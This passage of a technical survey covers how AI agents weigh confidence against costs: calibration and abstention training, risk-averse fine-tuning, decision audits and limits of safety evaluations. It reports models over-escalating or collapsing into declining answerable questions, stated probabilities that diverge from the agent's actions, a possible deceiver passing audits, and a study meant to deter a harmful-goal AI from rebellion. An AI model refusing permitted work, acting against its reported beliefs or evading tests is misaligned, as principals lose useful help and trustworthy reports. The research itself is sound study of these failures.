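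A habit like that can look like good judgement. When demand followed a bell curve instead, the best order was 184 in the high-margin condition and 117 in the low-margin condition. GPT-4 ordered 181 and 176, so a tester who looked only at the high-margin condition would have judged it almost perfect.

Liu and colleagues also tried to rule out risk aversion by raising demand to between 901 and 1,200, so that every order in that range made a profit. GPT-4's average orders were then within about 1.2% of the best ones. They took the remaining errors as evidence that the bias doesn't come from risk aversion. But a guaranteed profit still varies with demand, so a risk-averse agent could have reason to order less. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the prompt in this version included the formula for the best order. If it did, the formula could explain why the orders improved so much.

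*AIM-Bench* ran a similar experiment over 20 rounds and measured anchoring, the tendency to order close to average demand instead of the best amount. A score of 0 means the model placed the best order, and 1 means it ordered the average. GPT-4o scored between 0.925 and 1, and GPT-4.1 scored about 0.4. DeepSeek-V3 scored about 1.4, so it ordered less than average demand when it should have ordered more. Only Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite showed no anchoring.

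The scores cover only the high-margin condition, where the best order is above average demand. A model anchored on the average and one that prefers to avoid leftovers would both order too little there, so the scores can't separate the two explanations. However, when a new prompt encouraged slower, more reflective reasoning, Qwen-2.5's score fell from 0.70 to about 0.26. This favours anchoring, because a real preference for avoiding leftovers would be less likely to disappear with extra thought.

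The two studies disagree about whether models chase recent demand more than people do. In both, each round's demand was independent of the last, so a good agent should ignore the previous round's demand when placing an order. *AIM-Bench* measured the correlation between each order and the previous round's demand, and found less chasing than in people. Liu and colleagues counted how often a model moved its order towards the previous round's demand. When all levels of demand were equally likely, GPT-4o did so after 83% to 100% of its largest misses, compared with about 17% to 38% for people. But that count gives a change of one unit the same weight as a change of 50, and people often left their orders unchanged. A model that makes many small adjustments can therefore appear to chase demand more than a person who makes a few large ones.

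Neither experiment varied a shop's current sales separately, so neither can distinguish anchoring on current sales from anchoring on the average or the latest demand.

### Newer results and outside programs

None of the models named above is among the strongest of late 2026, and newer agents may well do better. But in *AutoVend* (2026), published in October, four of five agents did worse than a rule-based stock policy. The agents managed stock for 20 vending sites over 180 simulated days, with delays between ordering and delivery.

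An agent can work around the problem by gathering the facts and letting a formal solver calculate the order size. In *Ask, Clarify, Optimize* (2026), agents that did this had costs 26.8% lower than a baseline when deliveries took one day, and 33.8% lower when they took seven. The baseline tended to use cautious, fixed rules of thumb. The solver helped most where both leftover stock and shortages were expensive.

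A model can also write the ordering rule. In *LLMs Can Design Near-Optimal OR Algorithms*, GPT-5.6 Sol designed a rule that subtracts expected stock from a target and orders the difference, up to a cap. One version counts uncertain future stock as less than its average, so it orders more when future stock is less certain. Once a program runs a rule like this, the size of the hedge no longer depends on the agent's reasoning that week. The rule still needs the right costs and a sound forecast, and in Grady and colleagues' test, agents sometimes wrote a good rule and then failed to run it.

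## Training models to weigh confidence against cost

An agent that orders 60 units for the shop when it should order 100 may be making one of two mistakes. It may be 99% sure of a drop in demand when such drops come only 90% of the time, or it may correctly believe 90% but ignore the cost of a shortage. Training the agent to state more accurate probabilities fixes the first mistake, and training it to follow a better decision rule fixes the second. A developer can also train the agent to be more cautious in general, which would correct the order in both cases but would also change many decisions that were already right.

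### Why right-or-wrong rewards teach guessing

Developers train reasoning models largely by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the rewarded attempts more likely. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". If a model is 10% sure of an answer, guessing has an expected reward of 0.1 and declining has a reward of 0. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* proves that declining is never the best response under such grading. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks it examined gave no credit for declining, and the tenth gave partial credit.

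The penalty for wrong answers determines how sure a model should be before it answers. If a wrong answer loses 9 points, for example, the model should answer only when it is more than 90% sure. The paper argues that one model could be best at every penalty if the test states the penalty. Otherwise, a cautious model will score higher than a bold one when the penalty is large, and lower when it is small.

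### Training the probability

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to state its confidence after each answer. Let c be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let q be the stated confidence. The reward is:

c − (q − c)²

The first term rewards right answers. The second is the Brier score, which penalizes wrong answers given with high confidence and right answers given with low confidence. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, stating 70% confidence earns 0.70 − 0.21 = 0.49 on average, while stating 100% earns 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40. When the model reports its confidence honestly, its expected reward is the square of its chance of being right, so it also gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

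Both terms are necessary. With the Brier term alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer it knew was wrong and stating 0% confidence. Replacing the Brier score with the logarithmic score brings the problem back, because an honest answer at 50% confidence would score 0.50 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence would score 0.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, on 20,000 questions, many of which lacked some of the text needed to answer them. After training, its average gap between confidence and accuracy was 3 percentage points, compared with 37 for the same model trained on right-or-wrong rewards. The two models were almost equally accurate, at 62.1% and 63.0% respectively. Asking the second model to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence reduced its gap only to 34 points, so most of the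 improvement came from the change in reward.

On six other sets of questions, the gap was 21 points, about half that of the model trained on right-or-wrong rewards. That is still far too large for the ordering agent, which should order 100 at 90% confidence and 60 at 97%. The reward also does little to correct errors in that range. A stated confidence of 97% when the true figure is 90% lowers the expected reward by only 0.07², or 0.0049, but costs the shop $44 a week. The proof in *Beyond Binary Rewards* extends to other bounded proper scores, so a developer could choose one that penalizes errors near certainty more heavily. *RL-ARC* (October 2026) keeps the Brier version and also uses confidence that the model outputs during its reasoning.

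### Penalizing wrong answers

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, trained copies of Qwen3-1.7B to either answer or decline puzzles about characters who always lie or always tell the truth. A right answer earned 1 point, "I don't know" earned 0, and a wrong answer lost a penalty that differed between copies. With no penalty, the model almost never declined and got about 15% of the puzzles wrong. With penalties of 1 to 5, it got under 2% wrong, declining 5–10% of the easy puzzles and 60–95% of the hard ones. With a penalty of 20, it declined every puzzle.

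They repeated the experiment on competition mathematics with Qwen3.5-4B. The last two columns below show the points the model would score per 100 problems, calculated from its results.

| Penalty in training | Right | Wrong | Score if an error costs 1 | Score if an error costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | 77 | −25 |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.25% | 81 | 25 |
| 10 | about 63% | 2.75% | 60 | 35 |

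Compared with the model trained at a penalty of 1, the most cautious model gives about 25 fewer right answers and 3.5 fewer wrong ones per 100 problems. That trade is worthwhile if the penalty for a wrong answer is 10, but not if it is 1. Mohamadi and colleagues also trained a single model on a mixture of penalties and stated the applicable penalty in each prompt. This model declined to answer only slightly more often as the penalty rose, and it didn't match the separately trained models.

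The choice of penalty is easy to get wrong. *TIAR* (2026) points out that rewards of 1 for a right answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer fix the confidence threshold for answering at 50%, however harmful a mistake is. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) varied only the reward for declining. Raising it from −1 to −0.9 should make a model decline only when it is less than 5% sure, but the share of questions answered dropped sharply. Further increases up to 0, which should have raised the threshold gradually to 50%, had little consistent effect.

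Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Abstention as an Action* how this kind of training can produce a model that declines everything. If answering every question loses points on average, training pushes the model to answer less, which leaves fewer chances to reward a right answer. Developers often add a term that keeps the model close to its original behaviour, but its effect also weakens as the model answers less. The average reward rises towards zero, so the training run appears to be going well. In one test, a model with 1.5 billion parameters took fewer than ten training steps to stop answering questions it could still solve.

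Training doesn't always end in collapse. The puzzle model that Mohamadi and colleagues trained with a penalty of 10 declined 97% of the easy puzzles at step 80, but only 10% by step 300.

A common training method can also cancel the effect of a larger penalty. It samples a group of responses to each question, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose one of eight responses gives an answer and the other seven decline. The answer's scaled reward is about +2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, whether the penalty is 1 or 20. Right and wrong answers then carry equal weight, so a model that rarely answers learns a confidence threshold of 50% instead of the 95.2% that a penalty of 20 requires. Mohamadi and colleagues avoided this by using a version without the division.

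Che and colleagues recommend training the model to state its confidence, using a proper scoring rule and a reward for correct answers, and applying the threshold only when the model is in use. The principal can then change the costs without retraining. Mohamadi and colleagues provide some evidence for the opposite choice, since their mathematics models scored higher than one trained to state its confidence whenever errors carried a penalty. Training with a fixed penalty may therefore work better when the costs never change, as long as the developer watches for collapse. An agent whose costs vary between tasks needs a reliable probability.

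### Teaching the expected-cost calculation

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju supplied the probability so they could study each model's decision rule separately from its estimate of its own accuracy. They told the model how accurate a simple statistical rule was on similar cases, for example 91% for loan applicants with credit scores above 700. The model made a prediction, then chose whether to act on it or escalate. From these choices, they estimated each model's implicit threshold, the accuracy at which it would escalate half the time.

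| Model | Implicit threshold | Cost of an error, in reviews, that would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% | none |

A threshold above 100% means that, by the fitted trend, the model would usually escalate even if it were certain to be right. The prompts gave no costs, so the other thresholds weren't wrong in themselves. But a company that replaced GPT-5-mini with GPT-5-nano would start treating errors as about five times as expensive without deciding to.

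The researchers then told two models that an error cost four times as much as escalating, so a model should escalate when its confidence is below 75%. They counted how often each model made the right choice.

| | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No costs stated | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

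Giving Qwen3.5-9B the costs or more room to reason didn't help much unless it had both. More reasoning alone improved its predictions, but the model also escalated less, so it acted too often.

Fine-tuning worked better still. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained Qwen3.5-9B on written calculations that used the accuracy given in the prompt to compare the expected costs of acting and escalating. For example, if the accuracy is 91% and an error costs as much as 20 reviews, acting has an expected cost of 0.09 × 20 = 1.8 reviews. Escalating costs one review, so the model should escalate. The training covered hotel bookings, loans and online comments, with errors costing from 2 to 50 times as much as a review. After training, the model made the right choice in 98.3% to 100% of cases, depending on the task and wording. It also made the right choice in 100% of cases involving film recommendations, which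 weren't in its training.

Without the accuracy figure in the prompt, the model was right only about 84% of the time. It still calculated correctly but made up the accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%. Even the 84% overstates how well it did, because a model that wrote 80% every time would act at cost ratios of 2 and 4 and escalate at 8, 10, 20 and 50, which is often correct whatever its real accuracy. At a ratio of 4, where the threshold is 75% and the real accuracy matters most, the model was right in only 48% to 68% of cases.

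The training therefore taught the model to do the arithmetic but not how far to trust its own predictions. A program can do the same arithmetic, as one did in RiskEval using the models' stated confidence. The ordering agent would still lack a sound estimate of how often its forecasts come true.

### Evidence that only looks informative

A model can also act on uninformative evidence. Aggarwal (2026), in *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, asked 12 models whether a price would rise over the following days, which is close to a coin toss. The models could give a probability, search the web or decline. They gave a probability 6.5% of the time when they saw only the question, and 54.0% when they also saw a professional-looking panel of market indicators.

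A second experiment tested whether the panel's information or its appearance led models to give a probability. The models gave one in 24.5% of cases with a short panel, 37.6% with a full panel of real figures, and 36.8% with a full panel whose figures all came from the wrong date. The increase came mainly from three Claude models, whose combined rate rose from 1.4% with the short panel to 40.3% with either full panel. Four models never gave a probability, and three nearly always did.

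The 54.0% rate overstates how reckless the models were, because it counts every answer, even a probability close to 50%, and the prompt set no penalty for answering. Only 7.5% of responses to the full panel gave a probability at least 15 points away from 50%. Still, the probabilities scored worse than answering 50% every time, and fabricated figures should not have changed the decision at all. An instruction to first consider whether anyone could know the answer cut the rate from 54.0% to 10.2%, while an equally long instruction to be thorough cut it only to 47.6%.

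Aggarwal then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on 540 invented examples, mostly about dice, coins, jars and timers. Half of the unanswerable examples included an impressive but irrelevant panel, and Aggarwal paired these with questions that could be answered from the panel. The trained model gave no probabilities on the original 40 price questions. Across six training runs, it declined 62% to 100% of a set of unanswerable cryptocurrency questions and none of the answerable ones.

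The model declined none of 48 answerable questions about future events, such as whether a timer would ring before the hour, so it hadn't simply learned to decline questions about the future. It also declined all 54 unanswerable questions about the present, such as what a hidden die showed.

However, the training was fragile. A stricter output format left the model no room to reason, and its accuracy on answerable questions fell from at least 88.9% to between 46.3% and 77.8%, depending on the run. Some runs also stopped declining unanswerable questions and tried to search for the answer. One run of a variant trained on 516 examples gave real probabilities on all 48 unanswerable cryptocurrency and weather questions.

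Training the model to decide when to answer also made its stated probabilities less accurate. The training examples used only two probabilities, 90% and 10%. Under the strict format, the model stated an average confidence of 84.0% on answerable questions but was right only 57.2% of the time. An agent trained this way could decline the right questions and still give its principal probabilities too inaccurate to use.

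### Training on the worst responses

The remaining methods train a model to be cautious in general. One changes reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the reward is a second model's prediction of how much people will like each response. Training for the average reward lets many good responses make up for a few terrible ones. *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) instead uses CVaR to train on the lowest-reward responses. It starts with all the responses and later narrows to the worst, so that the model first learns to write good ones.

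For one level of caution, the aim is to maximize:

the average over prompts of CVaR_α(r − β × ln(π/π_ref))

Here r is the reward. The second term penalizes a response that has become much more likely under the trained model (π) than under the original (π_ref), and β sets the size of that penalty. The parameter α sets what share of responses count, starting from the worst, so at α = 0.1 training is aimed at improving the worst tenth.

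In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning*, Liu and colleagues trained one model for a range of α, so the user can adjust α without retraining. During training they varied α and passed it to the model through a small set of added parameters. This gave better control than writing α in the prompt. They tested the model at levels of α it hadn't seen in training. In the table below, higher scores are better, and harmlessness and film reviews use different scales.

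| Model | Harmlessness, worst 20% | Harmlessness, worst 80% | Positive reviews, worst 20% | Positive reviews, worst 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at the worst 10% | 8.48 | 9.14 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Fixed at the worst 90% | 5.57 | 8.74 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Adjustable | 8.54 | 9.19 | 0.67 | 0.90 |

Constant extreme caution appears to lower the harmlessness score very little. At the mildest setting, the model fixed at the worst 10% scores 9.14 and the adjustable one 9.19. But this score measures only harm, not how much useful help a cautious model withholds. The film reviews suggest a larger drop, 0.79 against 0.90, though scores varied by about 0.2 between runs. These results come from a model with only 70 million parameters. Liu and colleagues also tested models with up to 8 billion.

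The adjustable setting controls how bad the model's own responses may be. An agent can't use it to estimate how likely demand is to drop or whether a shortage costs more than a surplus. An agent trained this way might be less likely to write something harmful and still order the wrong amount.

### Training a cautious character

Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, trained caution about money and other resources. They hope that an AI system with harmful goals would then accept a modest, reliable payment for cooperating instead of gambling on a rebellion. Their target is "constant absolute risk aversion", in which the utility of x dollars is:

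−e^(−0.01x)

With this utility, an even chance of $100 or nothing is worth a sure $38. The agent should still take a good gamble, such as a 75% chance of $600 over a sure $5. Applied to costs, the formula matches the entropic rule with θ set to $100.

Dhoot and colleagues described this character in 12 short documents, with first-person statements such as "I am risk-averse, not timid". A frozen copy of the model read each document and acted as a teacher. A second copy, the student, responded to 960 open-ended situations without seeing the document, and training moved its word probabilities towards the teacher's. None of these situations used the format of the later test, a menu of gambles with numerical probabilities.

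The researchers trained two Gemma and two Qwen models. On average, the Gemma students came close to their teachers on the test, but the Qwen students improved much less. When the researchers changed the format, for instance by replacing probabilities with words or requiring a tool call, the best Qwen students made the target choice 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% for models trained directly on the original format. The Gemma students had no such lead, and some of the Qwen students' lead may come from choosing the best of 12 students, as the optimizer's curse would predict.

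Statements about what the agent is like worked better than step-by-step rules in all four models, and adding worked examples usually made the results worse. As a side effect, the training made all four models more likely to prefer immediate rewards, which could be a problem in an agent that has to pay for protection weeks before it needs it.

### When the costs run the other way

People often object that training caution will cause mistakes when caution is the expensive choice. Whether it does depends on what the model has learned. An agent that follows the utility formula compares the outcomes of every action, so it doesn't automatically favour large orders. If the costs of missing and leftover units swap, it correctly orders 60 at 90% confidence. An agent that has only learned to order more when unsure would still order 100.

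The formula fails in a different way, by making the agent hedge too much. At the original prices, an agent with this utility would order 100 unless it was more than about 99.98% sure of a drop, even for a shop that can easily absorb the loss. The same agent would choose a sure $500 over a 99% chance of $1 million, because gains beyond a few hundred dollars add almost nothing to its utility. Dhoot and colleagues chose the formula for resources the agent itself controls, not for running a business on someone else's behalf. In their tests, the caution carried over only weakly to another user's money.

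Their results also include a case of excessive caution. On test items where the target agent would be nearly indifferent about taking the gamble, and where there was no menu of options, the larger Gemma student answered without calculating and was too cautious every time.

Few of the other studies would reveal this fault. Aggarwal tested only questions on which declining was the safe choice, and lists other cases as future work. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju always made an error cost at least twice as much as a review. An agent trained on either task could learn that holding back is safe. Given the urgent security fix from the earlier example, it might escalate and wait three days, even though applying the fix at once would do far less harm. To prevent this, its training should include cases in which waiting, declining or escalating is the worse mistake.

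### Why rare losses are hard to learn from

If an agent learns only from actual results, its hedges will often turn out to be unnecessary. Suppose a developer trains the ordering agent on simulated weeks, each with a 90% chance that demand drops. If the weeks are grouped in eights, demand will drop every week in about 43% of the groups. In those groups, ordering 60 looks $40 a week better than ordering 100. With enough groups, the occasional $800 losses correct this error. But if the loss had a one-in-1,000 chance each week, about 99.2% of groups would not include it.

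*Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) shows that a penalty for wrong answers can produce a training signal without teaching the model how to solve the problem. It studied models that had to solve problems within a fixed length of text. If every attempt in a group is either wrong or unfinished, a right-or-wrong reward gives them all the same score, and the model learns nothing from the group. A penalty scores the unfinished attempts above the wrong ones, so the model learns to withhold answers even if it has never seen a right one. Models trained with penalties submitted fewer correct answers.

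CVaR concentrates training on the worst results in a batch, so it can't train a model on failures that the batch doesn't contain. If a model writes a dangerous response once in 10,000 attempts, a batch of 1,000 has less than a 10% chance of including one. When CVaR trains on the worst tenth of that batch, those responses will usually be poor but not dangerous.

A developer can make rare losses more common in the training data, but the agent may then learn to overestimate how likely they are. Elkan raised a similar problem with adding examples to favour one kind of mistake. To keep the probabilities right, the developer should give a loss that appears 100 times too often about a hundredth of its usual weight in training.

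In a simulation, the developer knows the true probabilities and can reward the agent according to expected cost instead of the actual result. At 90% confidence, an order of 60 would always score −$80 and an order of 100 would always score −$36, whether or not demand dropped that week. The written calculations that DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju used for fine-tuning work the same way, so the model can learn the rule from every example, even if no error occurs. But someone has to supply the probabilities, and a developer may have only a rough guess for the rarest losses.

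## Checking that an agent hedges for the right reason

A tester can keep the forecast fixed and change the shop's sales and the costs to find out whether a trained agent is hedging, copying current sales or simply avoiding shortages. With enough variations, the tester can also measure how strongly the agent responds to sales and to costs.

### An audit of the ordering agent

The audit described here is an illustration that combines methods from several papers, not an established test with published results. The shop has a single customer next week, and the agent must order either 60 or 100 units. The tester states the chance of low demand, meaning that the customer will take only 60 units instead of 100. Four things vary independently:

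- current sales: 60 a week, 100 a week or no figure
- cost of a missing unit and a leftover unit: $20 and $1, $1 and $1, or $1 and $20
- stated chance of low demand: ten values from 1% to 99%
- reversibility: the order is final, or the supplier will deliver missing units the same day for $4 each

This makes 3 × 3 × 10 × 2 = 180 versions. The three sales conditions follow *Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents* (2026), which presents a choice neutrally and then with each option in turn as the status quo. *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (2025) also uses a control, comparing games with and without a default option. But the default in those games was the option with the most points, so accepting it was often sensible. In the ordering audit, current sales don't help predict next week's customer, so an agent has no good reason to follow them.

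The tester states the probability so that errors in the agent's forecast can't distort the result. As DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju show, an agent that overrates its accuracy by five points will act as if its threshold were five points too low.

The tester then fits a logistic curve to the choices:

log-odds of ordering 60 = a + b × (log-odds of low demand) − c × ln(cost ratio) + d × s

The cost ratio is the cost of a missing unit divided by the cost of a leftover one. The value of s is ½ if the shop sells 60 a week, −½ if it sells 100, and 0 if the prompt gives no figure. The agent's threshold is the stated probability at which it is equally likely to order 60 or 100:

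log-odds of the threshold = (c × ln(cost ratio) − a − d × s) / b

If an agent minimizes expected cost, c equals b, and a and d are zero. The ratio c/b measures how fully the agent responds to costs, and d/b measures how much it anchors on current sales. A value of a far from zero indicates a fixed preference for one order.

Suppose b and c are both 2, a is 0 and d is 3. Then d/b is 1.5, so changing current sales from 100 to 60 affects the order as much as multiplying the odds of low demand by e^1.5, or about 4.5. The table shows this partly anchored agent alongside several others.

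| Agent | Threshold for ordering 60, missing $20 / leftover $1 | Threshold with the costs swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Minimizes expected cost | 95.2% | 4.8% |
| Partly anchored, shop sells 100 | 97.7% | 9.6% |
| Partly anchored, shop sells 60 | 90.4% | 2.3% |
| Follows the likeliest outcome | 50% | 50% |
| Avoids shortages whatever they cost | 95.2% | 95.2% |
| Over-hedges (c/b = 1.5) | 98.9% | 1.1% |

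If the stated chance is 93%, the partly anchored agent will usually order 60 in a shop that sells 60. That costs $18.80 more on average than ordering 100.

Same-day delivery reduces the cost of a missing unit from $20 to $4, which lowers the correct threshold from 95.2% to 80%. At 90% confidence, the agent should therefore order 60, which has an expected cost of $16, compared with $36 for the larger order. If its threshold stays near 95%, it is paying to avoid a shortage it could fix cheaply. When a missing unit costs only $1, the delivery offer should make no difference.

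If an agent switches orders abruptly, b can grow without limit, so the fit fails. The tester then knows only that the threshold lies between two neighbouring probabilities. The ten values should therefore include some close to each correct threshold, such as 90% and 97%.

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) fitted a similar curve to GPT-4o's decisions to answer or decline 1,000 factual questions. At about 77% confidence, the model was as likely to answer as to decline. The prompt encouraged caution but gave no costs, so we can't tell whether 77% was too high or too low.

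Wording can change such results. Kumaran and colleagues told models how confident they had to be to answer a question. The prompt used for GPT-4o had little effect on Gemma 3 27B, which declined fewer than 5% of the questions until the required confidence reached 80%. They tried 20 paraphrases and used the one that worked best. In an audit, the tester should report results for several wordings, because the principal won't always find the best one.

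### Whether the stated belief drives the action

Outside the audit, the agent makes its own forecast, and the probability it reports may not be the one it acts on. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, test for this by asking a model for a probability and a decision in separate conversations. Their main condition is:

the action is independent of the outcome, given the stated probability

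Among cases with the same stated probability, the agent's choice shouldn't help predict what happens. Suppose an agent states a 90% chance of low demand in each of 100 weeks. It orders 60 units in half of those weeks and 100 in the other half. Demand is low after 49 of the 50 small orders and 41 of the 50 large ones. The 90% is right on average, but the agent's orders separate weeks with a 98% chance of low demand from weeks with an 82% chance. At the original prices, it ordered correctly in both groups, using a better forecast than the one it reported.

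Yamin and colleagues also require that the agent's choices shift towards actions that suit an event as its stated probability rises. They tested GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four medical diagnosis tasks. All 16 combinations of model and task failed the independence test. Taking the model's action into account reduced the squared error in predicting the diagnosis by an average of 15% for Llama and 5–6% for the others, so the stronger models' stated probabilities left out fairly little of the information in their actions. Choices clearly shifted in the right direction in nine combinations and in the wrong direction in one. The other six were inconclusive.

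Passing these tests doesn't prove that an agent believes what it reports. An agent that acted at random and reported random probabilities would pass the independence test, and a skilled deceiver might pass both. An agent that anchors by copying current sales can also pass if those sales don't predict demand, because its orders then carry no information about the outcome. So can one that over-hedges by requiring 99.99% confidence before ordering 60, because the tests require no assumptions about its preferences.

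Checking only the stated probabilities would miss other failures. In Aggarwal's tests, giving models a panel of market indicators made them commit to a forecast far more often, but moved their forecasts only about 3 percentage points further from 50%.

Researchers with access to a model's internal activations can change its confidence directly. When Kumaran and colleagues did this with Gemma 3 27B, the model declined 66.5% of questions when they pushed its confidence down as far as they could, and 7.0% when they pushed it up. This is stronger evidence that confidence affects decisions than a correlation would be. However, about a quarter of the effect came from changes in how the model turned confidence into a choice.

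### Separating bad forecasts from bad decisions

If the tester knows the true probability, they can work out how much of a loss comes from the forecast and how much from the decision. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, use this split:

total regret = belief loss + optimization residual

Total regret is the extra expected cost of the agent's action compared with the best one, using the true probability. Belief loss is the extra expected cost of the action that the stated probability implies. The residual is the difference between them. With a true 90% chance of low demand and the original prices, the split looks like this:

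| Stated chance | Order | Belief loss | Residual | Total regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 60 | $44 | $0 | $44 |
| 90% | 60 | $0 | $44 | $44 |
| 97% | 100 | $44 | −$44 | $0 |

In the last row, the agent places the right order despite stating the wrong probability. It may be using a better forecast than it reports, or it may be copying current sales of 100. An evaluator who looked only at total regret would miss this problem.

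Sun and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 made no errors on their simplest problems when it used a medium amount of reasoning. On harder problems, models that had handled the simple ones perfectly did worse mainly because their beliefs were less accurate. Without reasoning, GPT-5.5 also made poor decisions on simple problems. Even when the researchers gave it the probability, it chose the matching action only 87% to 90% of the time.

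In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied gpt-oss-20b in a small text-based grid, where it had to collect a key and open a door. They used a trained program called a probe to estimate the model's belief about the current state from its activations, and they inferred how much it valued each state from its choices.

Let q be the estimated belief, g the inferred value of a state and T(s, a) the state that follows action a in state s. The expected regret is R + I, where:

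R = max over a′ of E_q[g(T(s, a′))] − E_q[g(T(s, a))]

I = E_q[max over a′ of g(T(s, a′))] − max over a′ of E_q[g(T(s, a′))]

R is the belief–action gap, or how much worse the chosen action is than the best one under the agent's belief. I is the value of the missing information, or how much the agent could gain by knowing the state before choosing. When the ordering agent is 90% confident, R is $44 and I is $36 if it orders 60, while ordering 100 reduces R to zero and leaves I unchanged. Only R counts against the agent, because a fair benchmark uses the same information the agent had, as the oracle does in Deb and Krishnan's simulated business.

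Across 3,194 decisions, reasoning reduced the average belief–action gap from 0.467 to 0.268 and raised the value of missing information from 0.214 to 0.314. Reasoning appears to have made the model's actions fit its beliefs better while leaving it less certain of its state.

The measurements are too weak to establish that. On states the probe hadn't seen in training, it identified the model's location correctly 34.8% of the time before reasoning and 13.1% afterwards. A weaker probe could make the model look less certain than it was. The inferred values predicted only 29.2% of actions before reasoning and 45.2% afterwards, compared with 25% for random guessing among the four actions. Okcu and colleagues also fitted the values separately before and after reasoning, so the two gaps may not be on the same scale. The ordering audit doesn't need inferred values because the principal states the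 costs.

### How many clean cases support a tail

It is easy to test what an agent does when told that something is 99.8% likely. It takes far more cases to test whether the agent's own 99.8% can be trusted. If its true error rate is e, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent cases is (1 − e)^n. Setting that chance to 5% gives a 95% upper bound on the error rate:

1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

*CORE-RL* (2026) uses the exact form to certify control policies. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) traces the approximation, known as the rule of three, to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

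| Decision | Confidence needed | Clean cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| Order 60 units at the original prices | 95.2% | 62 |
| Delete a database instead of waiting a week | 99.8% | about 1,500 |
| The same deletion, counting customers' losses | 99.96% | about 7,500 |

To support the 99.8% figure, the tester needs about 1,500 databases that the agent was at least 99.8% sure were unused, and proof that none of them was in use. If one was in use, the tester needs about 2,370 in total. Databases the agent was less sure about don't count toward either number.

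A 95% bound is stricter than minimizing expected cost requires. If the tester starts by treating every error rate as equally plausible, the expected error rate falls to 0.2% after about 500 cases without an error. But the bound doesn't depend on that starting assumption, which may be wrong.

How much evidence an evaluator needs can also depend on how bad each kind of error is. In one of Kaur's examples, approving an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as delaying unnecessarily. The evaluator starts by assuming that the harm rate is equally likely to be a given figure or half of it. If the higher figure is 1%, the evaluator needs 915 cases without harm to approve the model. At 0.1% it takes 9,204, and at 0.01% it takes 92,097. Many benchmarks are much smaller. A model with a harm rate of 0.1% would pass all 520 prompts of AdvBench, a well-known safety benchmark, 59.4% of the time.

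### Correlated cases and changed conditions

The rule of three can give an upper bound that is too low when cases resemble one another. A common correction, which Kaur describes as approximate, divides the number of cases by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of cases in each related group and ρ is the correlation within groups. Suppose the 1,500 databases come from 60 companies with 25 databases each, and ρ is 0.1. The divisor is 3.4, so the databases count as only about 440 independent cases. The upper bound rises from 0.2% to about 0.7%, which no longer supports immediate deletion.

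Testing safeguards separately doesn't show how often they fail together. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues show that a hidden factor shared by every step can invalidate a calculation based on average rates. For example, a wrong deletion does much more damage if the backup also fails. If each has a 1% chance of happening, both happen one time in 10,000 when they are independent, but one time in 100 when the same hidden fault causes both. Separate tests of deletions and backups would show a 1% failure rate in either case.

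The risk also depends on the number of attempts. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues consider an agent that must pass four steps to complete a dangerous task and has failed all ten tests of each step. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, these results put the risk of completion at no more than 1% over 169 attempts, with 97.5% confidence. If the agent keeps its progress, the same limit holds for only ten attempts.

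A clean test record is also evidence only about the conditions tested. Kaur points out that, without some assumption linking test cases to real ones, no number of clean tests limits the failure rate in use. Kaur compared two safety benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries and found an average similarity of about 0.06, compared with 0.18 among the benchmark prompts. Prompts from real attackers might be closer to the benchmarks, but Kaur knew of no large public collection to check.

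For the ordering agent, 1,500 ordinary weeks may include no week with a new supplier. The tester should count new-supplier weeks separately, since pooling them with ordinary ones could hide a high error rate. If there are too few to put a useful bound on that error rate, the agent should hedge more or escalate when a supplier is new.

### Estimating rare failures from fewer samples

Some rare failures come from randomness in the model's own output. Given the same prompt, an agent might back up a database 999,999 times and delete it once. A tester can estimate this kind of risk by importance sampling, which takes outputs from an altered model that fails more often and then corrects for the change:

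estimated failure rate = average of f(y) × p(y)/q(y)

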